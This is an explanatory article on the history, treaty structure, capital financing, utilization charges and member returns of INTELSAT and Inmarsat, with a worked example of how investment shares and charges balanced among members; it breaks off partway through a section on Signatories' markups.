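# Intelsat and Inmarsat as intergovernmental organizations that sold commercial services

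## What INTELSAT and Inmarsat were and why governments created them

INTELSAT (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization) and Inmarsat (the International Maritime Satellite Organization) were intergovernmental bodies that operated communications satellites and sold capacity on them. INTELSAT began in 1964 and carried telephone calls, data and television between countries. Inmarsat, which began in 1979, connected ships with the shore and later also served aircraft and users on land. Each was based on a treaty between states, but the capital came from telecommunications bodies that the states named, mostly post offices and telephone companies. These bodies owned the organization, bought its services and earned a return on their investment. By 1996 INTELSAT had 139 member countries and 24 satellites, and Inmarsat had eight satellites, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring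 the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Inmarsat became a company in April 1999 and INTELSAT in July 2001.

### What a geostationary satellite does

A communications satellite receives a radio signal from one ground station, amplifies it, and sends it to another station far beyond the horizon. Satellites in low orbits cross the sky quickly, so antennas must track them, and continuous service requires dozens of satellites. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,780 kilometers above the equator, circles the earth in the time the earth takes to turn once, so it appears stationary from the ground and a fixed antenna can stay pointed at it. Arthur C. Clarke, a British air force officer and later a science fiction writer, proposed in 1945 that three such satellites could serve the whole planet.

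A geostationary satellite has a line of sight to 42 percent of the earth's surface. The fraction is (1 − R/r)/2, where R is the earth's radius (about 6,380 kilometers) and r is the satellite's distance from the earth's center (about 42,160 kilometers). At the edge of this area, the satellite is on the horizon, where hills and a long path through the atmosphere spoil the signal. If ground stations need the satellite at least 10 degrees above the horizon, the share falls to about 34 percent. Joseph Pelton, a former Intelsat official, gives a similar figure of almost a third in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025). Three satellites, one above each of the large oceans, therefore reach nearly every inhabited place. The drawback is a delay of about a quarter of a second, which callers notice.

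In the early 1960s nobody knew whether satellite communications would work as a business. The first transatlantic telephone cable carried 36 calls at a time and cost $30 million to $50 million. In the mid-1950s John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 calls and wondered whether it would be worth a billion dollars. *Communications Satellites*, David Whalen's short history for NASA, describes the obstacles. The available rockets were converted missiles that had not been designed to reach orbit, and a single large ground station could cost $10 million. In 1962 the Defense Department cancelled ADVENT, its own high-orbit satellite project, after cost overruns and delays, and many observers took the failure as the end of the idea.

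NASA had meanwhile paid Hughes Aircraft about $4 million for three smaller satellites called Syncom. The first failed in February 1963, apparently because the motor meant to place it in its final orbit damaged the electronics. The second, launched five months later, worked and relayed a single voice channel across the Atlantic.

### Why the United States wanted partners

In 1960, AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, for permission to launch an experimental satellite, and planned to follow it quickly with a working system. The US government had no policy ready, but over the next two years it decided to build a system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) attributes that decision to the space race, competition for influence in developing countries, and fear of an AT&T monopoly.

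The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first man, Yuri Gagarin, into space in April 1961. Two days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country lagged in rockets but led in communications satellites, so it could expect a quick success with them. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and Kennedy announced both in May.

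Developing countries mattered because both Cold War blocs were courting them and a satellite system would influence which broadcasts their people received. In his *Letter to the Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked for a global service with particular attention to "newly developing nations throughout the world". A purely American system would have served this aim badly. It would also have depended on foreign governments, because every international link needs a ground station at the far end, and the government there had to build it or let Americans build it.

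The third concern was that AT&T, left alone, would own the whole system and serve only the most profitable routes with medium-altitude satellites. In his February 1962 *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy called satellite communication "by nature a government-created monopoly" and refused to reserve it for a few existing carriers. He objected to narrow ownership, but he and his successors still wanted a single global system.

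Papers from the time largely support this account. The State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of diplomatic documents, includes the American position paper for a February 1964 meeting in Rome with 22 European governments. The paper's eight objectives include a system that reflects US political and technological leadership, care for less developed countries, and a single commercial system instead of competing ones.

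GAO gives a plainer explanation, that the technology was "risky and expensive" and a worldwide organization seemed the best way to bring satellite services to all nations, but this can only be part of the reason. Whalen argues in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* that AT&T and Hughes developed most of the technology privately and that a market existed before the government stepped in. AT&T's readiness to spend its own money suggests that private capital would have funded satellites over the North Atlantic, but it seems much less likely to have funded a system open to every country in the 1960s. The risk made partners welcome, but the political aims explain why the system had to be global and why governments had to agree on it.

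Officials still had to decide who would own the American part. The State and Justice Departments favored public ownership, while the Defense Department favored private ownership. Congress divided along similar lines, and a compromise passed only after a filibuster in the Senate. Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August 1962. In *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act*, Kennedy (1962) said its purpose was to create a commercial system to serve "our needs and those of other countries".

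The Act provided for a new private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which was formed on 1 February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). Telecommunications carriers bought half of its shares and the public bought the other half. Six of its fifteen directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the President appointed three. COMSAT raised $200 million, which its founders thought would pay for dozens of medium-altitude satellites.

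### From the interim agreements to a permanent organization

Accounts differ on who made INTELSAT a joint organization. Forethought stresses that the United States committed itself to cooperation without much foreign pressure, while Pelton recalls that the United States first considered a series of bilateral deals and that the Europeans insisted on an international body. The diplomatic papers support part of each account. The United States committed itself to cooperation in 1961, well before any negotiation. But in March 1964 COMSAT still preferred to deal with the Europeans one by one, and the European conference replied that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". The Americans had therefore already accepted the principle of cooperation when the Europeans shaped the form it took.

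Both sides knew that the United States was in the stronger position. The American position paper noted that U.S. bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, "when we have a monopoly of the boosters and of communication technology". The Europeans wanted assurance that this dominance would end. The two sides quickly agreed on interim terms that favored the United States, with a firm promise to negotiate permanent ones later.

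Two other sets of talks went less well. The Defense Department wanted to share the satellites, and its plan would have given the US government about half of their capacity. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join on those terms. The later permanent treaty allowed specialized uses of INTELSAT's satellites "other than for military purposes". American diplomats also met a Soviet delegation in Geneva in June 1964. The State Department's legal adviser had recommended that date because negotiations with the Europeans would by then be so far along that Soviet participation carried little risk. The Soviets objected to US majority control based on telephone traffic and to the terms that late joiners might face. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched a rival organization, Intersputnik, which remained small.

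Negotiators settled the interim terms in Washington on 21–24 July 1964, and the agreements took effect on 20 August. The text in the 

The Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set out the members' plan to place one or more satellites in synchronous orbit in 1965 and aim for basic global coverage in late 1967, at an estimated cost of $200 million. COMSAT would manage the work under an international committee in which each member's votes depended on its ownership share.

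COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes. It launched from Cape Canaveral on 6 April 1965 with room for 240 telephone circuits or one television channel, several times the capacity of a transatlantic cable. It could link only two points at a time, at first Andover in Maine and Goonhilly in England. INTELSAT III, two generations later, could connect many stations at once and carried up to 1,200 calls. Its first launch failed in 1968. By mid-1969 INTELSAT had three satellites over the Atlantic, three over the Pacific and one over the Indian Ocean, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. INTELSAT completed its global coverage almost two years later than its founders had planned, days before half a billion people watched the moon landing on 20 July.

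The interim agreement called for permanent arrangements by 1 January 1970. Talks opened in Washington in February 1969, but delegates did not agree on a text until May 1971, after three conferences. The treaty opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and entered into force on 12 February 1973, sixty days after two-thirds of the interim members had accepted it. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, counts 85 founding nations.

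These "definitive agreements" reduced American influence and, after a transition, ended COMSAT's role as manager. They also made INTELSAT a legal person from 1973, able to sign contracts, own property and appear in court. INTELSAT now owned the satellites, which the investors had owned jointly, in undivided shares, under the interim terms.

### Inmarsat and the sea

Ships cannot use cables, and in the 1970s they had no reliable link to the shore when far from land. The founders of Inmarsat wanted mainly to improve distress calls and safety at sea, but also everyday communication between ships, their owners, crews and passengers. The preamble to the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976) gives as a further reason that a very high proportion of world trade depends on ships. The United Nations' maritime agency sponsored the project, and the convention entered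 into force on 16 July 1979.

Inmarsat's members took far less technical risk than INTELSAT's had. COMSAT had launched its first Marisat satellite in February 1976 to serve the US Navy and other maritime customers, and a European series called Marecs followed in the early 1980s. Inmarsat leased capacity on both and did not launch its own satellite until October 1990. The case for a treaty organization therefore rested more on the need for a safety service open to the ships of every nation than on the difficulty of the technology.

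Amendments in 1985 extended Inmarsat's remit to aircraft, including communications for air traffic control. Members approved a further extension to land users in 1989, but by July 1996 too few governments had ratified it for it to take effect. Journalists were already using Inmarsat on land during the 1991 Gulf War, filing reports from telephones in briefcases. In 1994 the organization changed its name to the International Mobile Satellite Organization.

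### Parties, Signatories and the commercial clauses

Both organizations were based on two documents, a treaty and an operating agreement, which opened for signature together. Negotiators had devised this design in 1964. States that signed the treaty became Parties. Each Party then signed the operating agreement itself or named a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. Whoever signed the operating agreement was the Signatory. The United Kingdom's first Signatory was its General Post Office, a government department. Italy named the company Telespazio, Japan named KDD and the United States named COMSAT.

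The split let countries with very different telephone systems join on equal terms. It also separated political obligations from financial ones. The treaty set out the organization's purpose and the rights of states, while the operating agreement covered how much each Signatory invested, based on its use of the satellites, and how it earned that money back. Under Inmarsat's convention, a Party that had named a separate Signatory was not liable for debts under the operating agreement, though it had to keep its Signatory from breaching the treaty. National law governed dealings between a government and its own Signatory.

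The treaties also committed both organizations to operate as businesses. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the registered text of the 1971 treaty, makes INTELSAT's "prime objective" the provision, "on a commercial basis", of the space segment for international public telecommunications. The space segment means the satellites and the equipment that controls them; users owned their ground stations. The same sentence requires the service to be available "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world". INTELSAT therefore had to support itself financially and serve everyone, and its founders did not rank these duties.

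Inmarsat's treaty puts its purpose and its commercial obligation in separate articles. One states the purpose and lists distress and safety first among the services, and the other requires the organization to operate "on a sound economic and financial basis having regard to accepted commercial principles". "Having regard to" is looser than INTELSAT's wording and leaves more room for an unprofitable safety service. Neither treaty defines "commercial", so its meaning came from the rules on capital and charges.

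### Timeline

Inmarsat left the intergovernmental model in 1999, though writers often loosely date the model's end to around 2001. According to Katkin's chronology, INTELSAT began privatizing in July 2001, and private investors bought its satellite fleet for $5 billion in January 2005. Pelton's less detailed account dates the sale to private equity firms to 2001.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 1962 | Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act |
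| 20 August 1964 | Interim agreements create INTELSAT |
| 6 April 1965 | Launch of Early Bird |
| July 1969 | INTELSAT completes global coverage |
| 20 August 1971 | Definitive INTELSAT agreements open for signature |
| 12 February 1973 | Definitive agreements enter into force |
| 1976 | States adopt the Inmarsat convention |
| 16 July 1979 | Inmarsat convention enters into force |
| 1985 | Amendments extend Inmarsat's remit to aircraft |
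| 1989 | Members approve the extension to land users |
| April 1999 | Inmarsat becomes a private company |
| July 2001 | INTELSAT's satellites and business pass to the company Intelsat |

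## How members paid in capital and were paid back

INTELSAT and Inmarsat had to pay for satellites before those satellites earned any money. Most of the capital came from the Signatories, which also used the satellites and paid utilization charges, the prices each organization set for its satellite capacity. Because much of what a Signatory paid as a user returned to it as an owner, a high rate of return meant less than it would in an ordinary company.

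Under both operating agreements, each Signatory had an investment share, the percentage of the organization that it owned and had to finance. The organizations reset these shares every year to reflect how much each Signatory used the satellites. A Signatory that accounted for a tenth of the members' use was supposed to own a tenth of the organization.

### Capital calls and the capital ceiling

The Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998), a law ratifying INTELSAT's operating agreement of 1971, reprints that agreement in English. The Board of Governors, a committee drawn from the Signatories, decided how much capital INTELSAT needed and when the Signatories had to pay it. A Signatory with an investment share of 5 percent paid 5 percent of each call for capital, in US dollars or a currency freely convertible into dollars.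 The capital paid for designing and building satellites, for their control equipment, and for INTELSAT's other property, but not for developing rockets, except to adapt them to INTELSAT's needs.

Inmarsat's operating agreement, which accompanies the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization*, worked in nearly the same way as Intelsat's. Its definition of capital also covered leases, which mattered because Inmarsat began with leased satellites. An annex set the first investment shares because there was no record of use to base them on. If capital calls in this opening period exceeded half of the capital ceiling in any one year, the Council (Inmarsat's counterpart to Intelsat's Board) had to consider borrowing so that members could pay in instalments.

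Each Signatory had to fund its own capital contributions. According to the *Form 10-K* (1994) of COMSAT, the US Signatory, which is its annual report to the US securities regulator, the US government had neither invested in COMSAT nor guaranteed its investors' money or dividends. Private investors therefore funded the American stake, which was the largest in both organizations.

Each agreement capped the organization's capital commitments. The ceiling applied to the members' contributions, minus repayments, plus the amount still owed on signed capital contracts. INTELSAT's ceiling began at $500 million. Its Board could raise this by up to 10 percent, but any further increase needed the approval of the Meeting of Signatories, which included all the investors. Inmarsat's ceiling began at $200 million, and its Council could change it alone. Both organizations could borrow for investment only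 in exceptional circumstances, and these loans counted toward the ceiling.

INTELSAT's members must have raised their capital ceiling far above its original level. COMSAT put INTELSAT's outstanding contractual commitments at about $1,725 million at the end of 1993, more than three times the original limit even without counting members' contributions. The ceiling did not stop INTELSAT from growing, but the Board had to seek the investors' approval before committing them to much larger sums.

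### How revenue went back to members

The Board had to set utilization charges with the aim of covering running costs, a working fund, amortization, and compensation for use of capital. Amortization repaid members for the cost of a satellite over the years in which it lost its value. Compensation for use of capital was the return members earned on the money they still had invested. The Board had to allow for risk when it set the rate of compensation, and otherwise stay "as close as possible to the cost of money in the world markets". Inmarsat's agreement has the same wording.

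Signatories received no discount on their own use. The United Nations text of the treaty required one rate for all applicants for the same type of service, so Signatories were rewarded for investing only through repayment and compensation. Late payers owed interest. Intelsat's Board had to impose sanctions on a Signatory that had not paid its charges for three months, and Inmarsat's Council had to do so after four months.

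INTELSAT had to use its revenue in this order:

1. operating, maintenance and administrative costs;
2. the working fund, at whatever level the Board thought necessary;
3. repayment of capital to Signatories, in proportion to their shares;
4. money due to Signatories that had left;
5. compensation for use of capital, again in proportion to shares, from whatever remained.

Inmarsat normally followed the same order, but its Council could depart from it. Compensation to members came last, so it was the first payment to fall short in a poor year. The organization carried any shortfall forward and added it to the value of the members' shares. If revenue did not cover running costs, the organization could draw on its working fund, borrow, or call on members for more capital.

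Under their agreements, both organizations had to hold as little money as practicable beyond the working fund. They also had to keep transfers to a minimum, so a Signatory that owed charges and was due a repayment could settle just the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose an organization's only customers are its three Signatories, which have $1,000 million invested in it. In one year they pay $400 million in charges and the organization spends $150 million on operations, so $250 million goes back to them. Of this, $100 million repays capital and $150 million is compensation, a 15 percent return on their investment. The Signatories immediately reinvest the $100 million in replacement satellites, which keeps the capital at $1,000 million.

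Member A accounts for half of the use and owns half of the shares. It pays $200 million in charges and receives $125 million as an owner. Leaving aside the new satellites, its net cost is $75 million, which is half of the operating costs.

Suppose the Board raises charges by a quarter and use stays the same. Revenue rises to $500 million, and $350 million goes back to members. A pays $250 million and receives $175 million, so its net payment is still $75 million. The rate of compensation rises from 15 to 25 percent, but A gains nothing because the extra $50 million it receives equals the extra $50 million it pays in charges. When every member's investment share equals its share of use, raising or lowering charges does not change what any member pays net.

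This changes when a member's share of use differs from its share of ownership. If charges are again $400 million and ownership shares stay the same, but A's use rises to 60 percent while C's falls from 20 percent to 10, A bears $115 million. Its 60 percent of the operating costs is only $90 million. C receives $10 million more than it pays, although its part of the operating costs is $15 million, so A has in effect paid C $25 million.

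The $25 million compensates C for the $100 million of its capital that A is using. It consists of $10 million in repayment and a 15 percent return. At the next reset, A buys ten percentage points from C for $100 million, a tenth of the organization's value, and the payments between them stop. B has 30 percent of both use and shares, so it bears $45 million before and after the reset.

| Stage | Member | Use | Shares | Pays in charges | Receives as owner | Net cost |
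|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares match use | A | 50% | 50% | $200m | $125m | $75m |
| | C | 20% | 20% | $80m | $50m | $30m |
| Use has shifted | A | 60% | 50% | $240m | $125m | $115m |
| | C | 10% | 20% | $40m | $50m | −$10m |
| After the reset | A | 60% | 60% | $240m | $150m | $90m |
| | C | 10% | 10% | $40m | $25m | $15m |

In general, let u be a member's fraction of the use, s its fraction of the shares, R the total charges and O the operating costs. Its net cost is

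uR − s(R − O) = uO + (u − s)(R − O).

The term uO is the member's share of the operating costs. The other term is the member's payment to the other members for using their capital, and it is negative for a member whose share of ownership exceeds its share of use. The price level affects only this second term, which is zero when a reset makes s equal to u.

INTELSAT and Inmarsat were profitable only in a limited sense. They could report revenue well above their running costs and a good return on capital. But to the extent that members were the only users, they funded that return through their own charges and could not make money as a group. They bore all the operating costs and paid for every new satellite. They also had to raise their capital somewhere, and compensation they paid to themselves did not cover the interest. New money came in only when customers without shares bought capacity,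 or when a Signatory resold capacity to the public for more than it had paid.

Consistent with the example, COMSAT told investors that INTELSAT calculated its charges to yield 16 to 18 percent before tax on the part of a Signatory's capital that other Signatories or non-owners used. This return excluded capital that COMSAT used itself.

### Measuring use and resetting shares

INTELSAT reset shares on 1 March each year and whenever a Signatory joined or left. It based them on each Signatory's average daily charges for use over the previous six months, dividing the charges payable by the number of days on which they were payable. A Signatory charged $18 million over 180 days averaged $100,000 a day, as did one charged $9 million over 90 days, so the two received equal shares. Charges for fewer than 90 days did not count, so a country that used the satellites only for a brief event did not have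 to buy shares to match that use.

The Signatories then settled up through INTELSAT at a valuation equal to the original cost of all assets, less amortization to date and the organization's debts, plus any compensation still owed to members. If revenue in the worked example had been only $300 million, members would have received $50 million of the $150 million in compensation due to them, and the missing $100 million would have raised the valuation to $1,100 million. A would then have paid $110 million for its ten percentage points. The price depended entirely on the accounts, which independent auditors checked every year and any Signatory could inspect.

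On a free market, a stake that costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year would probably sell for more than $100 million when interest rates are low, but C had to sell at the accounting value. The rule favored members whose traffic was growing and prevented anyone from making a capital gain on the shares. This was reasonable in a cooperative whose members invested to use the satellites, but less attractive to a member that saw its stake as an investment.

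A Signatory's share could differ from its portion of total use. If its use had risen, it could ask to keep its old share, or to take only part of the increase, to the extent that other members volunteered to buy the rest. A member with growing traffic but little cash could therefore contribute less capital than its use would have required. In the mid-1990s, Signatories approved an amendment limiting any member's share to 150 percent of its portion of total use. They apparently expected some members to own considerably more than they used. Another amendment in 1996 would let the Board admit investors other than the Signatories.

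Inmarsat measured each Signatory's use over a full year. It divided every communication into two equal parts, crediting one to the Signatory of the country under whose authority the ship or aircraft operated and the other to the Signatory of the country on land. Attributing use was simpler at INTELSAT, where much of the telephone traffic ran on half-circuits. Each half-circuit linked one ground station with the satellite, so each end of a call had its own payer.

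By itself, this rule could have forced very large investments on countries such as Liberia and Panama, which register many foreign-owned ships. Inmarsat therefore made an exception for any Signatory whose ship and aircraft traffic was more than twenty times its land traffic. Such a Signatory could ask Inmarsat to count its use as twice its land traffic, or to give it a share of 0.1 percent if that was higher. A Signatory with $42 million of ship traffic and $2 million of land traffic could reduce its measured use from $44 million to $4 million.

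Investment shares and charges probably matched less exactly in Inmarsat than in the worked example, because calls from one country's ships or aircraft could pass through another country's ground station. For example, COMSAT and KDD, the Japanese Signatory, agreed that COMSAT could use KDD's station for aircraft over the Indian Ocean and serve KDD's customers over the Atlantic. The Signatory that handled a call and paid Inmarsat for it was therefore not necessarily the one whose investment share grew as a result.

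Inmarsat also protected its members from sudden bills by barring any share from rising or falling by more than half at a single reset, a limit INTELSAT's agreement did not have. If C's use had dropped from 20 percent to 5, its share would have fallen only to 10 percent. Where the limit held back an increase, the Council offered the leftover shares to members that wanted more and divided any remainder among all members.

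In both organizations the smallest permitted share was 0.05 percent, even for a member that never used the satellites. COMSAT put INTELSAT's total owners' equity at about $1,687 million at the end of 1993, so the minimum stake was worth roughly $840,000. Frieden's *Privatization of Satellite Cooperatives* (1996) notes that this low threshold let developing countries with little hard currency take part. A member that held the minimum and used nothing paid no charges, and at a return of 16 to 18 percent it would have earned about $135,000 to $150,000 a year from other members' use of the satellites.

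A new Signatory bought its share at the current valuation, and the existing members' shares shrank in proportion. A Signatory that left was entitled to its share of the valuation, less its share of the commitments INTELSAT had made before the Signatory gave notice. INTELSAT could spread the payment over the years in which the remaining members recovered their own capital, so a departure did not create a sudden demand for cash.

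### Liability beyond the investment

A Signatory could lose more than its share of the capital ceiling. If a tribunal ordered INTELSAT to pay a claim that insurance and its other financial arrangements did not fully cover, the Signatories had to pay the rest in proportion to their shares, regardless of the ceiling. For an uncovered claim of $200 million, a member with half of the shares would have owed $100 million and a member with the minimum share $100,000. COMSAT therefore warned its own investors that a Signatory's obligations were like those of a partner. A shareholder in an ordinary company, by contrast, can lose only its investment.

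Inmarsat's members had the same open-ended duty, but the two agreements used shares from different dates to divide the bill. INTELSAT used the shares in force when the payment fell due, while Inmarsat used those in force when the liability arose. If C's share fell from 20 percent to 10 percent after the liability arose but before the payment fell due, INTELSAT's rule would halve C's part of the bill and pass the difference to A. Inmarsat's rule would leave the cost with the members that owned the organization when the liability arose. That seems fairer, though it could oblige a Signatory to pay for a share it had since sold.

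Under both agreements, signatories could not recover from the organization, or from one another, for losses caused by unavailable, late or faulty service. The remaining risk of claims came mainly from outsiders, and it later became one of the arguments for turning both organizations into companies.

### Revenues, returns and the largest owner

The surviving figures are patchy, and most of them concern INTELSAT.

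| Date | INTELSAT | Inmarsat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1992 | COMSAT owns 21.9% | – | COMSAT |
| March 1993 | COMSAT owns 21.8% | – | COMSAT |
| 1993 | Target return of 16–18% before tax | – | COMSAT |
| End of 1993 | Owners' equity of $1,687m | – | COMSAT |
| March 1994 | COMSAT owns 20.2% | – | COMSAT |
| July 1996 | COMSAT owns 19% | COMSAT owns 23% | GAO |
| October 1999 | Annual turnover of about $1bn | – | Foley (1999) |

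These figures omit all years before 1992, as well as 1995, 1997 and 1998. They include INTELSAT's revenue only for 1999 and its target return only for 1993, and they include neither for Inmarsat. They also do not rank the owners below COMSAT. GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) explains that price and cost data for satellite services were generally unavailable or hard to use, so GAO relied largely on interviews.

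The turnover figure is a round number from an INTELSAT official, who told Foley he expected turnover to approach $3 billion within a decade. A return calculated from this figure and the 1993 equity would be unreliable, because the two are six years apart and the capital may have changed a great deal in that time.

Since shares followed use, COMSAT's share must have fallen in the early 1990s because other members' use of INTELSAT grew faster than American use. The March 1994 reset reduced COMSAT's share by 1.6 percentage points. If the valuation was close to the owners' equity, the other Signatories paid COMSAT about $27 million for that reduction. COMSAT's share later rose, and the company named its increased ownership of INTELSAT as one reason for higher earnings in the second quarter of 1999.

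INTELSAT used the 16 to 18 percent as a target when setting charges. On equity of $1,687 million, that is $270 million to $304 million a year, but members paid much of this to themselves. COMSAT reported revenue of $26 million from its INTELSAT ownership in 1993, after subtracting the charges it had paid. In the worked example, a member whose share matches its use always pays more than it receives. COMSAT may therefore have owned a larger share than it used, which would fit the cut in its share the following March, or it may have recorded its part of the operating costs elsewhere. The $26 million does not measure INTELSAT's own profit in either case.

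INTELSAT's owners were also changing. Its head, Conny Kullman, said around the end of 1998 that companies with shareholders held most of its equity. TerraDaily quotes him as calling these companies private, partly private or on their way to privatization. Such companies had more reason than a post office to ask what their capital could earn elsewhere.

### Did the organizations overpay their owners?

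Frieden accuses both organizations of breaking their own rules in their owners' favor. By his account, they had accumulated large retained earnings, revenue they had neither spent nor paid out. He argues that their governing documents required them to lower utilization charges once revenue exceeded what they needed for future investment, but that they instead raised the compensation paid to Signatories above market interest rates. Frieden is not a commercial rival and generally defends the cooperative model, but he gives no figures to support the accusation, which he bases on a 1995 conference paper by James Earl.

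Frieden states the requirement more plainly than the operating agreements do, as they contain no article requiring a cut in charges when revenue passes a certain level. The pricing rules come closest, because they direct the organizations to aim to cover their costs. But those costs include compensation, so the Board or the Council could justify higher revenue within the pricing rules by raising the rate of compensation.

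The rule on the rate itself supports Frieden more strongly, since it ties compensation to the cost of money in world markets plus an allowance for risk. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 6 percent in 1993, so INTELSAT's target of 16 to 18 percent implied an allowance of ten percentage points or more. This seems high for an established organization whose owners were also its main customers. GAO also observed that investors might regard both INTELSAT and Inmarsat as good risks because of their owners' ties to governments.

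Income tax on some members does not seem a good reason for INTELSAT to have paid all of them a higher return. The operating agreement excludes Signatories' income taxes from INTELSAT's costs, and government-owned Signatories may have paid no such tax. INTELSAT could still have argued that its target was a return before tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 35 percent, COMSAT would have kept between 10.4 and 11.7 percent, which was not extraordinary for an investment in shares.

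Large retained earnings were also hard to reconcile with the duty to hold little cash. The Board could decide how big the working fund should be, but any further surplus was supposed to go to members as compensation. If members received more compensation than the set rate allowed, the valuation rule deducted the excess from the value of their shares. A higher rate removed this deduction, because the extra money then counted as compensation due. A more innocent explanation for at least part of the earnings is that an organization about to order satellites had little reason to pay members and then call the same money back, especially when its rules required it to keep transfers small.

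When the rate went up, members whose shares matched their use gained only from customers without shares. Suppose that such customers account for a tenth of all use in the worked example, and that A accounts for half of the members' use. With total charges of $400 million, the outsiders pay $40 million and A's net cost is $55 million. With charges of $500 million, the outsiders pay $50 million and A's net cost falls to $50 million, because the extra $10 million from the outsiders reduces the members' costs. Kullman told TerraDaily that the number of non-Signatory customers had grown by more than 30 percent in 1998, so this effect was becoming more important.

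Ordinary telephone users could lose in the same way. A Signatory could pass the full utilization charge on to its customers, add a markup, and keep the compensation. American customers had some protection because COMSAT's regulated rates were calculated partly from its net revenue from INTELSAT, but customers of an unregulated monopoly had none.

Frieden's charge therefore applies better to the compensation rule than to the pricing rules he was criticizing. INTELSAT's target return was hard to reconcile with a rate close to the cost of money, and customers without shares had the best reason to object. Inmarsat's rules were almost the same, but the case against it is weaker because there is no figure for the rate it paid to show whether it broke them.

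## What was sold, who sold it and how prices were set

The utilization charges that financed the members' returns were wholesale prices. INTELSAT and Inmarsat sold capacity mainly to their own Signatories, which used it themselves or resold it to telephone companies, broadcasters and shipowners. Neither organization controlled what the final customer paid.

### Circuits, transponders and television at INTELSAT

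INTELSAT earned most of its revenue from telephone circuits, which it sold as half-circuits. Two half-circuits carried one conversation. *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson, 1988), a RAND study partly funded by the US State Department, lists the revenue from each service in 1987.

| Service | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time telephone and data circuits | $427.1m | 82.3% |
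| Occasional television | $24.8m | 4.8% |
| Domestic leases | $21.3m | 4.1% |
| International television leases | $17.1m | 3.3% |
| Other | $28.5m | 5.5% |
| Total | $519.0m | 100% |

Domestic leases carried traffic within a single country, often to remote areas without good land lines. At the end of 1987, nineteen countries held such leases on terms that let INTELSAT take back the capacity. A country that wanted more security could lease or buy a transponder, the unit on a satellite that receives a band of frequencies and retransmits it. INTELSAT's 1971 treaty ranked most domestic traffic below international traffic. It made an exception for links across the high seas or another country's territory, so a call between California and Hawaii ranked with international calls.

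Satellites suited television because one signal could reach many ground stations at once. Television companies could lease capacity for between one and 24 hours a day, with a minimum term of one or two years. They could also book as little as ten minutes at short notice, and revenue from these bookings rose and fell with sports and political events.

INTELSAT's smaller services included backup for broken cables, links for remote communities with little traffic, and capacity that it leased to Inmarsat. In 1984 it also began selling business links that used small ground stations on or near the customer's premises. Business customers had 14 half-circuits at the end of that year and 3,646 three years later.

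INTELSAT carried 150 channels at the end of 1965 and had 96,074 half-circuits in full-time use at the end of 1987. Annual growth slowed from about 25 percent in 1980 to 7 percent in 1987. The charge for a half-circuit fell rapidly during the 1970s, then stayed at $390 a month from 1981. At that price a full circuit cost $9,360 a year, split between the users at its two ends. In 1987 INTELSAT cut the charge to $370 for customers who signed up for five years. US consumer prices had risen by about a quarter since 1981, so even the unchanged $390 charge had fallen in real terms.

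INTELSAT charged more for a digital half-circuit than for an analog one, at $585 a month without a long-term contract or $450 a month on a five-year contract, but new equipment could fit about four conversations onto each digital half-circuit. A customer could therefore replace four analog half-circuits costing $1,480 a month with one digital half-circuit costing $450. Each replacement lost INTELSAT more than $1,000 a month in revenue, unless the lower cost attracted new traffic.

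### Ship, aircraft and portable terminals at Inmarsat

Ships that used Inmarsat carried a dish under a protective dome, and a mechanism kept the dish pointed at the satellite as the ship rolled. Smaller terminals handled only text messages, aircraft had their own antennas, and users on land carried portable sets. In 1996 ships still accounted for 70 percent of Inmarsat's business, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), and no other organization offered mobile satellite service worldwide.

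A call from a ship went through the satellite to a ground station, usually run by a Signatory, and then into the telephone network. The ship could choose any station within view of the same satellite, so Signatories competed for ships' calls. By contrast, a telephone company that wanted INTELSAT capacity usually had to buy it from its own country's Signatory.

### A call from the United States to France

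GAO used a telephone call between the United States and France to illustrate how INTELSAT's services reached the public. The call and the money for it moved roughly as follows:

1. The caller dials through a long-distance carrier such as AT&T and pays that carrier's retail price.
2. AT&T leases the American half-circuit from COMSAT, which pays INTELSAT the utilization charge for it.
3. A ground station in the United States sends the signal to the satellite, which relays it to a ground station in France.
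4. The French Signatory, France Telecom, pays INTELSAT for the other half-circuit and delivers the call over its own network.
5. AT&T pays France Telecom part of what it collected from the caller.

The treaty left the carriers free to negotiate how to divide the revenue between themselves. INTELSAT did not deal with the caller or with AT&T. It charged COMSAT and France Telecom for a full-time circuit whether or not anyone was talking on it, and later returned part of the money to both as owners.

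The Signatory was usually also the telephone company, as France Telecom was. The United States separated the two roles. Regulation's *The Great Satellite Shootout* (1985) describes COMSAT as a "carrier's carrier", the only link between American carriers and international satellite traffic. Katkin explains that Signatories were meant to supply capacity to carriers and users in their home states, and many had no competitor there. Gleason, a US Commerce Department official, testified that many participants in the two organizations operated as monopolies at home and in international markets. The price of a call therefore depended much more on the Signatory and its national regulator, if it had one, than on INTELSAT.

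### Markups and the dispute over direct access

GAO cites an analysis that found Signatories generally charged "large markups" on INTELSAT and Inmarsat services, on top of the return they earned as investors. GAO does not say how large the markups were and treats them only as possible evidence that Signatories benefited from their protected position.

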